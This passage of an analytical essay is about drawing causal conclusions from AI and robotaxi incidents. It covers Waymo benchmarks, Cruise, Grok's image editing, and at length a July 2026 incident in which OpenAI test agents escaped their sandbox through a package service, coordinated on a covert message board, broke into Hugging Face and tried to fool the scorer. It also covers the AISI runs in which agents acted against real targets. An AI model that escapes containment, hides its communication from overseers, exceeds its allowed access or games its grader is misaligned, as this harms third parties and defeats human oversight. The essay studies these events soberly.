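Such accounts can still mislead by omission. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, and in its 2026 postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. Some users doubted this, and the published evidence is not enough to tell whether they were right. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic cleared old reasoning to save money, not to reduce delays. A company short of computing power would have a reason to make that change and to lower the default effort, and Anthropic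 told Fortune that compute is a constraint across the industry. Such a motive would not make the technical account wrong, but it would make similar changes more likely in future.

InfoQ also reports complaints that the postmortem left unanswered. Some users said that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. Another user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced their removal. He wrote a script to counter five faults in Claude's behaviour, and his results improved. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis of the word limit, but the script targeted all five faults at once, so it's unclear from the improvement which one mattered.

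Outside engineers also criticised how the companies responded. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. He found its first explanation thin but welcomed the second. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the 2026 postmortem came about seven weeks after the first of the three changes it described. Some users told Fortune that they felt "gaslit" in the meantime. Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

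Companies also choose which failures to investigate publicly, and all three of these followed loud complaints. In its account of the April update, OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced and did not examine that version's sycophancy. Yet Altman had received the first puzzling emails from users in March, weeks before OpenAI released HH.

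## Before-and-after comparisons: robotaxis and Grok's image editing

When a company changes a service for everyone and keeps no holdback group, outsiders can only compare the record before the change with the record after it. That comparison is more useful if the company publishes exposure (how much the service is used) or later withdraws the changes in stages. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver in each city. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained an image-editing feature on the social network X in December 2025, and restrictions on that feature followed in two steps.

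### How Waymo builds its comparison

A federal order requires operators of driverless cars to report their crashes. Waymo counts its cars involved in crashes of a given severity and divides by its driverless miles. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Waymo's injury crash rate is currently 82% below the human rate with this correction, and would be about 74% below without it.

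The human rate also depends on where people drive. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is often the busy part of town. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all at Waymo, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate λₛ in each cell *s*. They then averaged these rates, weighting each by the miles *m*ₛ that Waymo drove there:

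benchmark = Σ *m*ₛλₛ / Σ *m*ₛ

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a busy cell and 2 in a quiet one, and split their miles evenly between the two, so their average is 4. If the robotaxis do 80% of their driving in the busy cell, the adjusted benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. A robotaxi fleet with 4.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it.

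In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. The increase was 12% to 20% in the county that includes Phoenix, and in Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase.

Expansion can change the benchmark a great deal. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes an early testing phase in San Francisco when the cars drove in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the driving shifted to denser areas, and the benchmark rose to more than 30% above that average. If it had started 5% below, the expected crash rate would have risen by at least 37% even if the cars drove as well as before.

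Another paper from Waymo, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. People driving at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. The benchmarks on Waymo's public dashboard adjust only for place, not time, because their traffic data are annual averages.

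### The latest results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas, up from 56.7 million at the end of January 2025. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The April to June column comes from subtracting the mileage Waymo had published to the end of March from the June total.

| | Miles to June 2026 | Share of miles added April–June | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
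|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 23% | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 30% | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 30% | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 10% | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6% | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 100% | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

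The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, analysed the federal crash reports independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting every crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people, though over few miles. The whole estimate is based on 64 crashes.

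Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing fleet of human-driven cars mostly shows the value of automatic braking. But a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards that report totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and minor incidents, an objection that is harder to answer with a rate.

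Some of robotaxis' advantage in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no passenger to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless cars in the federal crash reports had no passenger. In the 167 driverless crashes Jang used to compare severity, someone was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 14% of those without. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between robotaxi and human crashes to empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its advantage in airbag crashes is about as large as its advantage in injuries.

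Occupancy can also change as a service grows. If cars carry passengers more often and the share of crashes involving an empty car falls from 52% to 30%, Jang's figures imply that injuries per crash would rise by almost a quarter with no change in how the cars drive.

### When the pooled rate misleads

Waymo has expanded its service in several ways at once. It began offering freeway rides in three areas in November 2025, according to a blog post quoted by TipRanks. It told California's utilities regulator that a new vehicle, the Ojai, would join the Jaguars in its paid service. By September 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. A single incident rate for the whole service can fall even when the rate rises in every part of it.

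In this invented example, a robotaxi company doubles its miles, and most of the growth is on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

| | Miles before | Crashes before | Rate before | Miles after | Crashes after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface streets | 90 million | 63 | 0.70 | 120 million | 96 | 0.80 |
| Freeways | 10 million | 2 | 0.20 | 80 million | 20 | 0.25 |
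| All roads | 100 million | 65 | 0.65 | 200 million | 116 | 0.58 |

The rate rose by 14% on surface streets and by 25% on freeways, but the pooled rate fell by 11% because freeways, where the rate is lower, went from 10% to 40% of the miles. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Applying the old mix of roads to the new rates gives 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.745, which is 15% higher than before.

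Adjusting the human benchmark for road type would reveal the problem. If human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles on surface streets and 1 on freeways, the benchmark falls from 3.7 to 2.8 as the share of freeway miles grows. The company's advantage over human drivers shrinks from 82% to 79%.

But the adjusted comparison can also mislead when the advantage differs from place to place. If a company had Waymo's present injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles and drove the same number of miles in each, its pooled advantage would be 83%. If its injury rate then rose by 10% in both cities, but San Francisco, where the advantage is larger, came to account for 80% of its miles, the pooled advantage would improve to 87%. Only the separate city figures would show that the driving had got worse.

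Waymo publishes figures by city and compares only surface streets to avoid mixing road types. It leaves out freeway driving until there are enough miles to analyse. The dashboard also omits cities with too few miles for statistical comparison, so the totals cover five of the places where Waymo operates. If expansion into unfamiliar streets causes trouble, it would appear first in the newest cities.

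The totals are also cumulative, so old miles dilute new ones. The miles from April to June make up only 19% of the total. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the overall advantage would have fallen from 82% to 79%. It didn't fall, since CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) also gives 82% in its March figures. If the human rate in each city stayed the same, the two rounded percentages imply that Waymo had roughly 30 to 40 injury crashes in those months, or 0.6 to 0.8 per million miles. So the rate didn't double, but a rise of 15% wouldn't show up in these percentages.

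That is good evidence about the combined effect of everything Waymo changed on surface streets that spring, but not about the effect of any single change. Waymo pools all its software and hardware releases, reasoning that smaller groups of miles would give weaker statistics. To find out whether the Ojai crashes more often than the Jaguar, researchers would need the miles each model drove in each city over the same months.

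### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, expanded in San Francisco with much less public data. In August 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate throughout the city at all hours. A week later, on 17 August, a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire truck. According to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, the car had entered the intersection on a green light and the fire truck was answering a call.

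The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was by then investigating two recent crashes. It asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until the investigation was complete and the company had taken corrective action. According to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*, Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. If those limits were half the previous numbers, Cruise had been running about 100 cars by day and 300 at night.

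If each car drives as much as before, halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of crashes, whatever their cause. A drop in crashes would have been equally consistent with faulty software, harder streets or longer hours. Investigators would have learned more from the crash rate per mile. If the rate had fallen after the cut, they could have suspected a cause that depends on fleet size, such as remote staff having too many cars to help. If it had stayed the same, they could have ruled out that kind of cause but none of the others.

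Even this limited test needed more crashes than would occur in a few weeks. Suppose a fleet had ten reportable crashes in the nine weeks before a cut that halved its mileage. It would expect five in the next nine weeks if its crash rate per mile stayed the same, and 2.5 if that rate also halved. The chance of seeing two or fewer crashes would be 54% if the rate had halved, but still 12% if it had not changed.

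The cut also could not separate the effects of the changes that regulators had just allowed, because it left both the new hours and the wider area in place. It probably kept the same ratio of day cars to night cars, too. Restoring the old hours with the same number of cars would have tested the effect of the hours, but the crash rate might have changed for reasons unrelated to how well the cars drove, because human drivers crash more often late at night. A service that adds daytime hours to night driving should expect its crash rate to fall even if the cars are no better. The cut still made sense as a precaution, because fewer cars put fewer people at risk during the investigation, and the DMV could order it without knowing the cause.

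The investigation continued after the fleet was halved. On 2 October a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Because a suspension stops all driverless crashes, it provides even less evidence about their cause than a fleet cut does.

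Evidence from both before and after the expansion is more useful. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses mileage reported to state regulators to compare Cruise's crashes per million miles in San Francisco with those of human drivers. Cruise's rate was significantly higher than the human benchmark under both its pilot permit and its deployment permit. It was also higher than Waymo's. Because Cruise's rate was high under both permits, the August expansion alone is unlikely to explain it.

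Researchers can't make this calculation from the federal reports alone, because the federal order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 but had to leave them out of its rates. Using mileage from another source is risky. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several jurisdictions by autonomous miles driven in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, but cautions that the incidents and mileage don't match.

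Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so allows Cruise to be included. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. However, a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

Jang also found that companies fill in the federal form differently. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for crashes with no operator between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Including cars with a remote operator adds another 120, nearly all of the non-Waymo crashes. A study of the industry that counted only crashes with no operator would therefore be based almost entirely on Waymo.

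### Grok's image editing

Grok's image editing was a new capability, available to the public on one of the world's largest social networks. Late in December 2025, X users found that they could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Musk reposted some of the results, including images of himself, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The table lists the restrictions alongside the published measurements.

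| Date | What changed | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Users begin editing photographs of people on X | – |
| 29 December to about 8 January | No restriction yet | 3 million sexualised images out of 4.6 million |
| One day in the week of 5 January | No restriction yet | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can generate or edit images | – |
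| 14 January | X blocks edits that show real people in revealing clothing | – |

The hourly figure comes from Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, who analysed the images that the Grok account posted on X over 24 hours. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), published on 7 January, dates those 24 hours to earlier the same week. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates them to late December, but Bloomberg's report was the original.

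The larger estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok produced in the period. About 65% of the images were sexualised, which scales up to 190 a minute. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 appeared to show children, or about 100 images in the sample. Because that count is so small, chance alone could move the estimate by about 20% either way. The 3 million estimate depends far less on chance than on how the reviewers defined a sexualised image.

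CCDH's estimate works out to about 11,400 images an hour over 11 days, 70% more than the hourly rate Oh found for a single day. Neither estimate measures how many people were harmed. SpaceDaily notes that CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown.

Both estimates end at about the time of the first restriction, so they cover the peak but can't show the effect of either restriction. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that use had peaked earlier in the month, but gave no figure for the days since.

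The order of the restrictions would have been informative if their effects had been measured. The 9 January restriction, which Nolan (2026) reported the same day, limited who could use the feature but didn't change the feature itself. The 14 January restriction limited what the feature would do. Before either, Grok was producing about 420,000 images a day. Suppose that after the first restriction, paying subscribers made 40,000 a day. If 65% were still sexualised, free users would have added volume but been no more likely than subscribers to misuse the tool. If the share had dropped to 20%, free users would have been the riskier group, or perhaps people behave better when X has their payment details.

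The second step would then have measured the block's effect only among subscribers. X never tried the remaining combination, with image editing open to everyone and the block in place. An outsider can't tell from this sequence whether the block alone would have been enough, which is the most useful thing to know for a company planning to launch image editing to a large audience.

A drop in output after 9 January could have had causes other than X's first restriction. In the same two weeks, several countries banned Grok, regulators threatened further action, and users may have tired of the joke. X added a second restriction five days after the first, which suggests that the first was not enough, but pressure from governments could explain the second even if the first had worked well.

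How Grok works is better evidence of the cause than the dates are. Nobody could have used it to undress a stranger in a photograph if it couldn't edit photographs, but the harm also depended on a gap in its refusals. Grok typically refused requests for nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes. This gap was a third factor, alongside the editing feature and the size of the audience, and the block of 14 January addressed it while leaving other kinds of editing available. Closing the gap before launch would have prevented much of the harm at any scale. A smaller launch with the gap open would have caused the same kind of harm, but less of it, because fewer people could have exploited it.

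X's partial withdrawal still allowed one comparison. The standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress images of real people after X had blocked such edits. The app's users may differ from X's, so simply comparing the two could confuse the effect of the block with a difference in users. But researchers who sampled images from both services before and after 14 January could have compared the change on X with the change in the app. This would have accounted for falling public interest, as long as it affected both equally.

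## Autonomy combined with scale: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Outsiders who studied robotaxis and Grok had little more than counts and dates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigators could also read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. The agents were taking a test and had no customers, but OpenAI was running many of them with a great deal of autonomy, so the investigators had to ask which of those two conditions was responsible.

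Hugging Face published a first account of the incident on 16 July 2026, before it knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do by themselves, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

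### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

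Some agents found they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Agents also reached the internet through the package service. On 10 July, one agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They copied private data and source code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

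The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the board, but many of the others had stopped running before the attack began. When it began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of them joined the attack. The board's users were a small share of all the agents in the test, at most 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more. OpenAI kept the exact number of agents it launched confidential.

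Hugging Face's logs could not have shown why the break-in happened, because the reasons were in OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) used more than 17,000 recorded events to trace the entry point and the spread through the company's systems. Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions and gives a more complete account of the break-in.

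### Tasks that no model could solve

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare "confluence" of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. The evidence is strongest for the impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

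The comparison is mostly fair, because agents with each kind of task ran on the same days and used the same package service. However, agents with solvable tasks may have finished sooner and had less time to find the board. The history of the boards supports the same conclusion. The agent that started the main board had concluded that it could not solve its task as instructed. Agents in training had started an earlier board in May, after one of them needed a file it could not reach.

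The two reports differ on how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite the benchmark's creators, who estimate 30–40%. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's scoring, which checked the flag but not how the agent got it, so an agent could have been credited with solving some impossible tasks by another route.

Without these tasks, far fewer agents would probably have looked for help. It is unknown whether any still would have, because OpenAI did not report a rerun with only the 700 solvable tasks.

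### Time to work

OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow, and agents with higher settings were more likely to use the board. If OpenAI assigned the settings without regard to the task, this is close to an experiment on autonomy. The number of reasoning tokens an agent used is weaker evidence, because an agent that found the board had more to read and do, which could itself raise the count. Hours of chatbot use in the ChatGPT trial are weaker evidence for the same reason.

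OpenAI published the effects of reasoning effort and task difficulty separately. Its records must contain every combination of the two, so it could check whether long runs were dangerous only when the task was unsolvable. If so, removing those tasks would make long runs much safer. If not, OpenAI would need to limit or supervise long runs on every task.

### The message board and the number of agents

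The message board could have made the number of agents matter much more. For example, suppose breaking into a system takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. The table gives the chance that at least one agent gets in.

| | Agents work alone | Agents share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 agents | 0.1% | 99.99% |

A board is useless to a single agent. A thousand isolated agents are a thousand times as likely to succeed as one, but their chance is still small. If the thousand agents share a board, a break-in is almost certain, because the three discoveries no longer have to come from the same agent.

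The record fits this pattern only in part. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read data from its servers, and a different agent was the first to run commands there. The agent that found the credentials had taken up the search because of a request on the board. Once it had a working method and another agent had reproduced it, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The board clearly accounts for how one agent's discovery became an attack by hundreds, but it is less clear that the board was necessary for any agent to get in.

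Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They say this is hard to know without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. A lone agent could not have done one kind of project, in which some agents left scripts that would report on the scoring process after their own runs had ended, when only other agents could read the result.

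At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. This provided a rough test of how much the attack depended on the number of agents. All eleven agents that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators were also gone by then. Activity fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents copying Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. The attack could continue without its coordinators and with far fewer agents, at least once the agents had gained access. The drop in activity had other possible causes too, since the attack had produced little that helped the agents with their tasks.

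### A route to the outside

The agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without internet access, but OpenAI already believed it had blocked direct access. Their route to the internet depended on both the shared package service and the models' ability to find flaws in it.

OpenAI had just tried to close the route. Agents had taken control of the package service in late June, and the volume of their activity knocked it offline on 4 July. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the old message board. OpenAI also withdrew a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. Early on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through a different flaw, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

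This before-and-after comparison shows that the fixes together were not enough. It doesn't show what each fix contributed, and some may have delayed the agents. Internet access was also not enough by itself for an attack on this scale. In May, agents in a training run with internet access used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, and some created repositories there, but OpenAI found no connection to the July break-in. The tasks and the stage of training also differed, so comparing the May and July events does not isolate the effect of access.

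### The model

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. These shares can't be converted into an attack rate for each model because OpenAI did not say how many agents of each model it launched.

Wijk and colleagues' data allow a better comparison among agents that found the board. The board's address appears in 1,074 of the research model's transcripts and 122 of Sol's. If about 35 (5%) of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, roughly 29% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 62% of the research model's. These percentages are rough because the 5% is an estimate and the two groups may have been on the board at different times.

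Even if the research model's prominence reflects a reliable difference between the two models, it could have several causes. The models are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. Its training also took place while the earlier message board existed. In one training run, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious, and that agents increasingly probed the systems around them. Training sometimes rewarded them for this.

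Rerunning the test could separate some of the conditions, for instance by giving the same model only solvable tasks. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This was a sensible precaution, but nobody can rerun the test with that model while it stays deactivated.

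### The reduced safeguards

OpenAI ran a new test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with a production system prompt and a production harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools). OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. It describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

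This test comes closest to a rerun with one condition changed, but OpenAI changed two, the prompt and the harness. Two more sets of runs, one with only the production prompt and one with only the production harness, would separate their effects. The test also measures what a model tends to do under each setup, and does not show whether 1,200 agents with a message board would have behaved as well.

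OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on transcripts from the incident, and the system flagged most of the dangerous actions. This shows that the reviewer can recognise such actions, but not what the agents would have tried next if it had blocked them. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the improvised board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

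### Disagreement about motive

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

Their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI classifier found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, so most had both motives. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely and say that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. They relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

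The difference matters because it adds a condition to OpenAI's list. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The belief was reasonable, since their instructions said that other approaches would fail, but OpenAI was not running such a check. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, the attack was largely an attempt to fool a check that didn't exist. If the agents had known this, they might have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone, but nobody has tested that either.

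OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards worked, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those questions.

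### The UK institute's 122 runs

The total number of runs is clearer for a smaller incident the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government, and its *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. The targets were real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

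Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. The 19 actions shouldn't be counted as 19 separate failures, because one run could produce several. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two came from a single run of GPT‑5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs.

Comparing the models also requires knowing how many runs each made. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs and Sol in one. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model made about 17, and chance would rarely produce such a gap. But if Mythos 5 made 90 runs and Sol only five, Sol's rate would be 20% and Mythos 5's 10%.

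AISI kept the conditions much more constant than they would be in a live deployment. Its blog post, quoted by Cyber Daily, describes a single challenge repeated 122 times, while the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) mentions two challenges. The model was the main variable, so the runs can't show the effect of the conditions they shared. AISI's technical report names five possible contributing factors, and those listed by Out-Law include the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what was forbidden online. To learn what each contributed, AISI would have to run the same challenges with the filters on, or with a clear prohibition, and compare the counts.

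The result shows that unsanctioned action against real targets can occur without tens of thousands of simultaneous agents. How often it would occur in ordinary use, where developers leave their filters on and few people ask for a cyberattack, remains unknown from this result.

### Many safeguards at once

OpenAI responded within days. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely, cut agents off from the package service and isolated their sandboxes more strictly. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model and the models derived from it. Its longer-term plan adds layers of network controls, automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, more alignment training, and clearer rules about who can stop a run.

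If no similar incident follows, that alone could not show which measure prevented one. At first, the absence of incidents would mean little, because OpenAI had shut down both the evaluation and the model, so there was no opportunity for a repeat. Suppose similar tests later resume and agents make 1,000 attempts to get out, all of which fail. By the rule of three, the combined defences let through at most about 0.3% of attempts. That would not show whether one layer stopped every attempt or each layer stopped some.

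OpenAI wants its defences to overlap, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. That is good security, but an ablation that removes one layer would show no effect if another layer also stops the attack. With better monitoring, OpenAI may also find more incidents even as its agents cause fewer.

Hugging Face also changed several of its defences at once. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced credentials, rebuilt servers, added controls and improved its alerts. A later period without intrusions could be due to any of these changes, or to OpenAI's agents no longer trying to get in.

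According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. OpenAI's remediation was outside the scope of the August investigation, so that question remains open. OpenAI could answer part of it by recording which layer of defence stopped each attempt. It plans to have its own models regularly attack its defences. If it ran those attacks in a sealed copy of the system, it could test the defences with one layer switched off at a time, and then with pairs of layers off, without putting another company at risk.
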